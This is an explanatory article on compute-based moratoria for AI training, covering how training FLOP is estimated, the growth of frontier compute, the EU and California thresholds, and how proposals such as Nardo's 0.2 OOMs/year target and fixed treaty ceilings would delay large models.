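# Compute-based moratoria on AI training: what makes a pause effective and what it would delay

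## Training compute and the kinds of limit placed on it

A compute-based moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on how much computing a developer may use to train a model, set low enough that nobody can train a larger one until the limit rises or lapses. A rule can have this effect without being called a moratorium. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many such limits since 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4. The compute rules in force in the European Union and California are much weaker, because they impose duties on developers of large models but don't limit the computing used in training.

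Estimating what a limit would delay requires knowing how much compute goes into training a model, how fast that amount is growing, and what happens to a developer who wants to exceed the limit.

### How developers make a model

A large language model is a program built around billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes two main stages of developing such a model. In the first, pretraining, the developer splits an enormous body of text into words and pieces of words, called tokens, runs them through the model, and adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. The model learns a great deal about language and the world this way, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

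In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, tune it towards the answers people prefer and, increasingly, use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) After release, the model uses more computing power each time someone asks it a question. A limit on training does not cover this use, which is called inference compute.

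Training a model consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. Each such step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers quote FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed.

### Estimating the total

If the size of a model and the length of its training text are public, anyone can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

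training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by an incoming number and add the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Llama Team report 3.8 × 10^25. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and gets 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a twentieth of Llama's total, even though Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on more than twice as much text. Mixture-of-experts models use only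 some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only those active parameters.

The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision Meta used. At full speed, the cluster would have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the chips achieved about 38% of their theoretical maximum. Anyone estimating the compute of a secret training run from its chips and duration has to guess that percentage.

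For many recent models even those details are missing. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, "confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, and "speculative" means within a factor of 30. An outsider can therefore often say only that a model is probably above a given compute threshold, so enforcing a threshold requires the developer's own records.

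A compute limit must also specify which computation counts. Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 counted only the final training run of each model, not the earlier experiments. By that measure GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, though its development as a whole probably used more. A limit on final runs alone would leave those experiments legal. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025.

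### Why compute became the thing to regulate

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, because they have to reserve the chips, but nobody can predict as reliably what the finished model will be able to do. Compute is therefore one of the few numbers available to a regulator who wants to act before a model exists.

The chips are also scarce and hard to hide. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), its first run on that scale, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Few organisations can assemble anything close to that many. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to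 build.

People disagree about how closely training compute is linked to capability. Developers have found for a decade that more compute and more data make better models, regularly enough that they plan around it. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that growth in compute explained a significant portion of the improvement in AI. But compute is a proxy for capability, so a limit on compute holds back capability only to the extent that the two move together. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability to an existing pretrained model.

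### How fast training compute is growing

Training compute grows so quickly that it is easier to measure in orders of magnitude (OOMs). An OOM is a factor of ten, so going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is one OOM. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOMs a year, because log10(5) is 0.7. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs, so compute doubles every 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

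Older estimates were slightly lower. In 2024 Epoch AI used a growth rate of 4 times a year, and its database in September 2025 gave 4.4 times, though for a broader set of notable models going back to 2010. The 2024 work also concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. This conclusion was about what industry could build, not whether anyone would pay for it.

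One of the latest public estimates for the largest known training runs puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP. It comes from a New York Times article that Internazionale published in Italian as *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). An undated summary by Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from |
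|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | Internazionale |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Internazionale |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama Team |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Internazionale |

Only the Llama figure comes from the developer. Taken at face value, the estimates show training compute growing by a factor of about 45 from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra over three years or slightly more, or three to four times a year. That is slower than Epoch's trend, but doesn't contradict it, because Epoch fits its line to the five largest models at any time from any company, while the OpenAI figure rests on a few very uncertain estimates. Still, 5 times a year is a somewhat high estimate of how fast any one developer's training compute would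 grow without restrictions.

Growth in training compute may slow even without a law. Developers have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to wait and start later with improved chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027 (range: August 2025 to September 2029). Unless developers then make up the difference by buying more chips, a ceiling imposed later in the decade would prevent less growth than today's trend suggests.

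### Four kinds of rule

People use "compute threshold" for rules that do quite different things. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's.

A developer can still carry out a training run that exceeds a reporting threshold. It may have to notify an authority, publish its safety plans or test the model for dangerous abilities, and it pays a fine if it doesn't.

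A licensing threshold requires developers to get approval before starting a training run above a set amount of compute. An official can approve the run, refuse it or set conditions, much as a medicines regulator does with a new drug. How much training the rule prevents depends almost entirely on how officials use this power. The rule amounts to a reporting requirement with extra paperwork if they approve every application within a week, and to a ban on all runs above the threshold if they never approve any.

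Under a ceiling, no one may train above a maximum amount of compute, and developers cannot apply for permission to exceed it. The ceiling may be fixed, or it may rise or fall on a schedule. It has an effect only if it is binding, meaning lower than the compute developers would otherwise use. In 2026 a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP would constrain no one, while one of 10^26 would rule out the run in the example. A binding ceiling is effectively a moratorium on models above a given size for as long as it keeps everyone from training them. A rising ceiling can have the same effect if it rises slowly enough. In the best-known calculation, from March 2023, a ceiling rising 58% a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) from a 2022 starting point would have kept models of GPT-4's scale out of reach until 2029.

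A complete halt forbids training new models of any size. Few proposals called pauses are this strict. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories could have kept training less powerful models, so the request was for a temporary fixed ceiling, though one defined by the system's power rather than by FLOP.

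### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classes such a model as having systemic risk (Article 51). Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the European Commission and lets it argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The main duties, in Article 55, are to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

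None of those articles requires developers to get permission before training a model. The closest provision to a limit is Article 93, which allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. That power applies to sale rather than training, and crossing 10^25 FLOP does not trigger it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The statute does not cap training compute or require a licence, but companies above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report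 critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The record since then fits that reading. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold. OpenAI trained and released GPT-6 Astra even though, if the New York Times estimate is right, it used nearly a hundred times the European threshold and nearly ten times the Californian one.

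The thresholds may be set at the wrong level even for triggering paperwork. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, 2026, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss highly capable models. He said Anthropic had backed that figure in SB 53 but had been recommending 10^25 for large developers since June.

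backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes post-training. A commenter pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That caution seems fair, but it doesn't make 10^26 FLOP an adequate threshold. A strong model trained with less than that escapes some disclosure under a reporting rule. If the same threshold were a ceiling, the developer could train the model legally, so the moratorium would not delay it.

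## How a slowly rising ceiling becomes a moratorium

Whether a ceiling on training compute amounts to a moratorium depends on where it starts, how fast it rises and who has to obey it.

### Conditions for an effective moratorium

A ceiling is an effective moratorium on models above a given size if it binds, keeps binding for a meaningful time, and covers everyone able to exceed it.

Whether a ceiling binds depends as much on how fast training compute is growing as on the number in the rule. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled the training compute of 123 landmark systems and found that it grew by about 0.2 OOMs a year between 1952 and 2010. A ceiling that started at the largest model of 1985 and rose at that rate would have constrained almost no one for the next 25 years. After about 2010, growth sped up to roughly 0.6 OOMs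 a year, and the same rule would have become a severe limit.

There is no natural cut-off for a meaningful delay, but the length of a training run gives a sense of scale. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A ceiling that held developers back for three months would delay them by about one run, and they could spend that time preparing the next, whereas a six-year delay would be meaningful.

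Covering every capable developer is the hardest condition to meet. If one stays outside the rule, the largest models keep growing and the rule only affects who makes them. The 33 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 came from twelve developers: seven American companies, three Chinese ones, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Epoch listed another 22 models that it could not confidently place below that level. A lower ceiling has to cover more developers, and outsiders know less about them. Epoch's projections include only notable models whose compute it can estimate, and it warns that for thresholds well below the largest models of the day, the true number of published models could easily be four times the projected number.

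### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that all nations, organisations and individuals keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 to 2050. It was posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and calculated that the limit would put off GPT-4-scale training until 2029.

Cleo Nardo modelled the idea on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. Governments with very different climate policies can all agree to 2°C, and Nardo wanted a clear, measurable limit for AI that people could likewise support for different reasons. A reader of the post pointed out that the analogy is loose, because the climate target caps total warming rather than warming per decade, while Nardo's limit keeps rising.

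The rate came from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI and first author of the 2022 study of compute trends. Training compute grew at roughly this rate before deep learning took off. At 0.2 OOMs a year, compute doubles every 18 months and grows 100-fold every decade.

Nardo took the actual growth rate in 2023 to be 0.5 OOMs a year, the top of the range Sevilla and colleagues had given for the largest models since 2015 (0.2 to 0.5, with a central estimate of 0.4). Training runs become 100,000 times larger in ten years at 0.5 OOMs a year, and in 25 years at 0.2.

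The target rate is also close to the rate at which chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOMs. A developer training right at a ceiling that rises 58% a year could therefore increase its spending on the largest run by only about 6% a year after inflation, whereas the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. So the target would allow developers to use nearly all the benefit of better chips, but would stop nearly all the growth in their budgets.

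Nardo suggests measuring compute against the limit by a model's effective training footprint, the total FLOP spent on it since its parameters were random. A developer who starts from an existing model inherits its footprint, and merging models adds their footprints together. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to just below the limit, then continue training it with the count reset to zero. Nardo would also scale the footprint up after a major gain in efficiency, but the post's date for GPT-4 uses raw FLOP, as do the dates below.

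### From a growth rate to a date

A growth rate alone doesn't say how large a model may be in a particular year. That takes an anchor, a date and compute level from which to count. Nardo looked at Epoch AI's chart of large training runs, read off about 10^24 FLOP for 2022, and dated that level to 1 January. Every year then adds 0.2 to the exponent, so the maximum training compute F is given by

log10 F = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

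To find out when the ceiling reaches a particular model, solve for the year:

year = 2022 + (log10 F − 24) / 0.2

Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which is 1.45 OOMs above the anchor. At 0.2 OOMs per year, the ceiling takes 7.24 years to climb that far and gets there on 29 March 2029. Nardo concluded that the target would be "an effective moratorium on models exceeding GPT-4 until 2029".

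The post also includes a table with one maximum for each calendar year, which gives a slightly later date. The 2029 maximum of 2.51 × 10^25 FLOP is too low for GPT-4, but the 2030 maximum is high enough, so on a strict reading of the table OpenAI would have had to wait until 1 January 2030. The nine-month difference hardly matters in a rough calculation, but a law would have to specify whether its ceiling rises continuously or once a year.

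Here are some of the table's rows, next to models and legal thresholds of about the same size:

| Year | Maximum training compute (FLOP) | What first fits under it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 × 10^24 | (anchor) |
| 2025 | 3.98 × 10^24 | GPT-3.5, released in 2022 |
| 2027 | 1.00 × 10^25 | the European Union's threshold |
| 2030 | 3.98 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| 2032 | 1.00 × 10^26 | California's threshold |
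| 2036 | 6.31 × 10^26 | Grok-3 and Grok 4 (2025) |
| 2037 | 1.00 × 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, also exceeds the limit. Nardo expected society to spend the years until 2029 adapting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the target, taken literally, allows no model above the limit to exist, and both already existed in March 2023. The proposal therefore makes sense only if models trained before the rule stay in use and the limit applies to new training.

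Even with that exemption, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 any further until 2029, though it could have kept selling the model unchanged. Fine-tuning GPT-4 produces a new model, whose footprint includes all the compute used to train the original. Since much of the recent progress in AI comes from training existing models further, this restriction might have mattered as much to developers as the limit on size.

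### How long nobody can set a new record

The same arithmetic works for any rising ceiling. Call the distance between the largest existing model and the ceiling, measured in OOMs on the day the rule takes effect, the overshoot. The standstill is the time during which nobody may train a model larger than the largest one that already exists:

standstill in years = overshoot in OOMs / permitted growth in OOMs per year

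On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Nardo's ceiling would have stood at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 had used about 16 times as much, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Rising at 0.2 OOMs per year, the ceiling would have taken six years to reach that level.

In the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a reader asked why anyone would want a fixed exponential increase and said they would prefer a moratorium until researchers understood AI better. The reply was that the target would itself act as a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had overshot it. The overshoot is essential, because a ceiling that started above GPT-4 would have had no effect until developers reached it, and from then on they could have trained a slightly larger model every year. Growth would have slowed, but there would have been no period in which nobody could set a new record.

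A slowly rising ceiling therefore produces a standstill only if developers have already passed it. Its growth rate then determines how long the standstill lasts.

Waiting to adopt the rule makes the standstill longer. Suppose the largest training run keeps growing by 0.5 OOMs a year while governments negotiate. The ceiling rises by 0.2 OOMs a year, so each year of delay adds 0.3 OOMs to the overshoot, and the ceiling takes another year and a half to rise that far. Because the standstill also starts a year later, it ends two and a half years later. At the 0.7 OOMs a year that Epoch AI now estimates for the largest language models, each year of delay would lengthen the standstill itself by two and a half years.

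By December 2026, Nardo's ceiling has reached only 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of what OpenAI appears to have used for GPT-6 Astra. If the whole world adopted the rule today, nobody could train a model with more compute than Astra for about ten years, until the start of 2037. If the largest run so far is Grok 4, as Epoch AI reports, the standstill would last eight and a half years.

The standstill has grown from six years to ten in a little under four years of delay, or about one extra year for each year of waiting. This is less than the one and a half years implied by Nardo's trend because the increase from GPT-4 to Astra was only about 0.4 OOMs a year. Still, adopting the rule now would be much harsher than adopting it in 2023. Developers would at first be unable to train a new model even as large as GPT-4.

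### How firm the 2029 date is

The date depends on an estimate of GPT-4's compute, a growth rate and an anchor, and reasonable people could choose different values for each. The table changes one at a time and keeps Nardo's values for the others.

| Changed assumption | Ceiling reaches GPT-4's level |
|---|---|
| None | March 2029 |
| GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | August 2028 |
| Ceiling rises 0.1 OOMs a year | June 2036 |
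| Ceiling rises 0.17 OOMs a year | July 2030 |
| Ceiling rises 0.3 OOMs a year | October 2026 |
| Ceiling rises 0.5 OOMs a year | November 2024 |
| Anchor of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2022 | March 2027 |
| Anchor at GPT-4's own level in March 2023 | March 2023 |

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is lower, but using it brings the date forward by only seven months. Epoch labels the estimate low-precision, though, and because the ceiling doubles every 18 months, each factor of 2 in the estimate moves the date by 18 months. If Epoch's figure were wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the date could fall anywhere between March 2026 and the end of 2030.

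The growth rate matters more. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 OOMs a year delays the date by more than seven years, while raising it to 0.3 brings the date forward by less than two and a half. Even rounding the rate shifts the date. Sevilla and colleagues found a historical trend with a doubling time of 21.3 months, or about 0.17 OOMs a year, and at that rate the wait for GPT-4 would last until the middle of 2030.

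Even a ceiling that rises by 0.5 OOMs a year, as fast as Nardo thought the industry was growing, would have put GPT-4 out of reach for 20 months after its actual release. This is because GPT-4 was well above the trend line that runs through Nardo's anchor. Some of the six-year standstill therefore comes from where the ceiling starts rather than how slowly it rises.

A starting point of 10^24 FLOP seems fair, since it would have allowed several of the best-known language models of 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on skills that appear only in larger models, lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and that of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA as between 5 and 6 × 10^23 each. If the ceiling is extended back to earlier years, GPT-3 still fits under the limit for 2020 and Gopher under the limit for 2021.

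The exception is PaLM, which Google described in a paper in April 2022. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the anchor. Nardo's figure was therefore reasonable for 1 January 2022 but out of date by the spring. Under the rule, Google would have had to wait until January 2024 to train a model with that much compute. PaLM's training compute would also have been a defensible anchor for 2022, and with that anchor the rule would have allowed GPT-4 two years earlier.

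If the ceiling had been anchored at GPT-4's own level, 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, there would have been no standstill, because OpenAI or anyone else could have trained a slightly larger model the next day. The ceiling would still have slowed developers down. It would have reached about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026, around a sixth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and runs on Astra's scale would have become legal at the end of 2030. A ceiling that grows at the same rate but is anchored at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 does create a moratorium.

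### Why the anchor lies in the past

Negotiators would be most likely to fight over the anchor, because so much depends on it. Nardo rejected the obvious choice, the size of the largest model on the day of the agreement, because it rewards stalling. With the industry growing at 0.5 OOMs a year and the ceiling at 0.2, delaying the agreement by a year raises the ceiling by 0.3 OOMs in every later year, so a company could permanently double the limit by dragging out the talks that long.

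A fixed date in the past removes that reward, because delay doesn't raise the ceiling and it makes the eventual standstill longer. The Paris Agreement similarly measures warming from pre-industrial levels, a baseline that no country can shift by polluting more before it signs.

Nardo declared 1 January 2022 the "Schelling date", after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who need to coordinate tend to settle on whatever option stands out. But the day of the agreement already stands out, as Nardo acknowledged by calling it the default, while an arbitrary date in 2022 would do so only if enough people repeated it.

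The past anchor has two further weaknesses. First, if existing models stay in use, a developer still gains by training the largest model it can before the rule takes effect. The anchor may even strengthen that motive, because a longer standstill means more years in which no rival can legally match the model. Second, the anchor deters stalling only as long as everyone believes negotiators will stick to it. They might do so with an overshoot of 1.2 OOMs, as in March 2023. At two OOMs and a ten-year standstill, they would be under heavy pressure to pick a later date, and anyone who expects them to give in has a reason to stall again.

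One reader thought that even in 2023 the ceiling would have had to start at the current frontier, because developers without a model comparable to GPT-4 would otherwise have refused to sign. That prediction may well be right, but a ceiling at the frontier would have given up the standstill that made the proposal a moratorium.

### A target without a policy

Nardo deliberately proposed no law, treaty or inspection scheme for reaching the target, so that people who disagreed about policy could still agree on the number. Several readers nonetheless judged it as a policy, asking what would happen if Meta ignored the limit or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. The reply in the discussion was that the number was a target, like the 2°C limit on warming, which had helped countries coordinate despite similar problems.

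The 2029 date assumes that everyone complies with the proposed limit. A target on its own meets none of the conditions for an effective moratorium, since it doesn't stop anyone. In mid-2025 the limit would have been about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and developers had trained all 33 models on Epoch AI's list with at least twice that much compute.

Enforcing it would also have become harder over time, because data centres are growing much faster than 58% a year. Lee calculated that in December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. If Microsoft had given the whole site to one model, it could have reached Nardo's ceiling in about nine hours, based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's training compute. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. The ceiling would be more than twice as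 high by then, but the site could reach it in about two and a half hours.

Some of the post's readers worried about what might happen to the spare capacity if the limit ended or somebody broke it. The more immediate problem for an inspector is that a run passing the limit within hours is over before anyone could notice an unusual electricity bill or a missing report. The inspector would therefore need to monitor what the chips are doing in real time or approve large runs before they begin.

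## Fixed ceilings: where proposals draw the line and what each would stop

Nardo's ceiling rises on a schedule, so it would eventually permit a model of any size. A fixed ceiling stays the same until someone lifts it, so if the largest existing model already exceeds it, nobody may train a larger one while the rule is in force, which could be for six months or several decades.

### The open letter of March 2023

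The best-known call for a fixed ceiling is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023. The institute called for a halt of at least six months on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The letter contains no figure in FLOP.

Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5 a year, or about 2.2 every six months. If every laboratory had complied with the six-month pause and growth had then resumed at its old pace, the largest runs from then on would have been a little under half as large as without the pause.

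The level is much harder to pin down, because "powerful" could refer to compute or to ability. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, and the outside estimates used so far are 2.1 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rival trying to stay below the line would have had to guess where it was. China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the lower GPT-4 estimate, yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) places V3 near the state of the art as of August 2025. A compute limit at GPT-4's level would therefore allow V3, but a limit on ability would forbid it.

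A limit on capability also comes too late to stop a training run, because developers can't test a model until they have at least partly trained it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues settle for a limit on compute, though they would prefer one on capability.

The letter also left unclear whether OpenAI could keep improving GPT-4 during the pause. A strict reading would have prohibited it, because almost any successful further training would have produced something more powerful than GPT-4, but a looser reading would have allowed it. The institute did not say what would end the pause either, though it wanted laboratories to spend the time developing shared safety protocols.

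The open letter's vagueness probably made it easier to sign, but an inspector couldn't have enforced its limit, and later drafters replaced GPT-4 with numerical thresholds.

### From 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture, proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP, called the Moratorium Threshold. It adds a Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they were following safety rules such as outside audits and risk assessments. The Danger Threshold is so low that outside estimates put even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at or above it.

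The treaty's ban covers more than training. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the Moratorium Threshold. In 2023 that would have meant shutting down ChatGPT, because both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP) were above the threshold. GPT-3 and most well-known language models from before spring 2022 could have stayed in use.

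Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The institute expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if it is built with anything like current methods. Their draft agreement of November 2025 also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would require approval and monitoring. Companies could keep using the models they already have.

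The third proposal is harder to classify because two papers describe its threshold differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls for stopping training runs above some threshold. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling found in regulatory proposals and says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny, which sounds more like a reporting or licensing threshold than a ban. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists 10^25 as the level above which the same proposal prohibits training. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group probably intended the stricter reading.

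Koopmanschap and Barten also give figures for two plans from 2025 with much higher ceilings. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, has the same limit on total compute but a stricter speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. Both would require licences from 10^25 FLOP. Miotti's ceiling on total compute thus rose a thousandfold in about two years.

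| Proposal | Ban above | Regulation or approval from | Known models above the ban | Would it bind in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | GPT-3.5, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and everything larger | Yes, on training and on use |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | The same | Yes, on training only |
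| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, if it is a ban | Not specified | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s | None by total compute | Barely by total compute; probably by speed |
| Miotti and others, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s | None by total compute | Barely by total compute; yes by speed |

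Nardo's rising ceiling would be about 10^25 FLOP today, ten times the ceiling in the two strictest proposals. Even Nardo's plan implied a ten-year standstill, and the two stricter proposals set no date for relaxing their limits.

The totals in the table are not strictly comparable, because the drafters count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most training with shorter numbers, but the treaty doesn't give a conversion. If two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10^24 FLOP) would fall below the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting operations both as they are and converted to 16-bit operations, then using the higher total.

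### When the speed limit matters more than the total

One of the speed limits in the two 2025 plans changes the compute ceiling. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, and one of 10^19 FLOP/s to about 10,000.

Suppose a developer trains for nine months, roughly the longest run that makes commercial sense by Epoch AI's calculation, and gets 38% of the chips' theoretical speed, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the 10^27 limit on the total, so the two limits are consistent. At the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, the developer would reach only 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If that limit applies to all the chips used in a run, this is the plan's practical ceiling, less than a tenth of the stated one, and nobody could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's.

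Aguirre's speed limit may also restrict clusters already in use. OpenAI used 100,000 or more chips for GPT-6 Astra. If they were at least as fast as the H100, a 2022 design, the cluster was at or above the limit, even though the training run apparently stayed just under 10^27 FLOP.

When these ceilings were proposed, no developer was ready to train a model that would exceed their limits on total compute. In 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A year later, developers are close to the ceiling. Grok 4 used about half of 10^27 FLOP, and at the current trend training compute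 doubles in five months. If the estimate for Astra is right, OpenAI's next larger run would be illegal under that ceiling.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for a high ceiling

A compute ceiling can restrict the largest training runs and still miss most of the important models. The best evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

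Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan both appear to have given the figure on 4 December, though press reports disagree about who did. One IT之家 article credited McCandlish, and another, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, credited Kaplan. backslashN attributes the figure to Kaplan's post on Anthropic's website and quotes a line saying that many of the models used "considerably less". McCandlish made the same statement on X.

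A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped none of those models. Under a ceiling of 10^27, Anthropic could have used ten times as much compute on each of them and still complied. Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but there is no public evidence that any Claude model has passed 10^27.

The effect of a 10^25 ceiling is less clear, because Anthropic didn't publish figures for individual models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a reporting threshold at that level would probably bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some of them lie between 10^25 and 10^26 and would have been stopped by a 10^25 ceiling. A 10^24 ceiling would probably have stopped nearly all Claude models, since even Qwen3-8B is above it.

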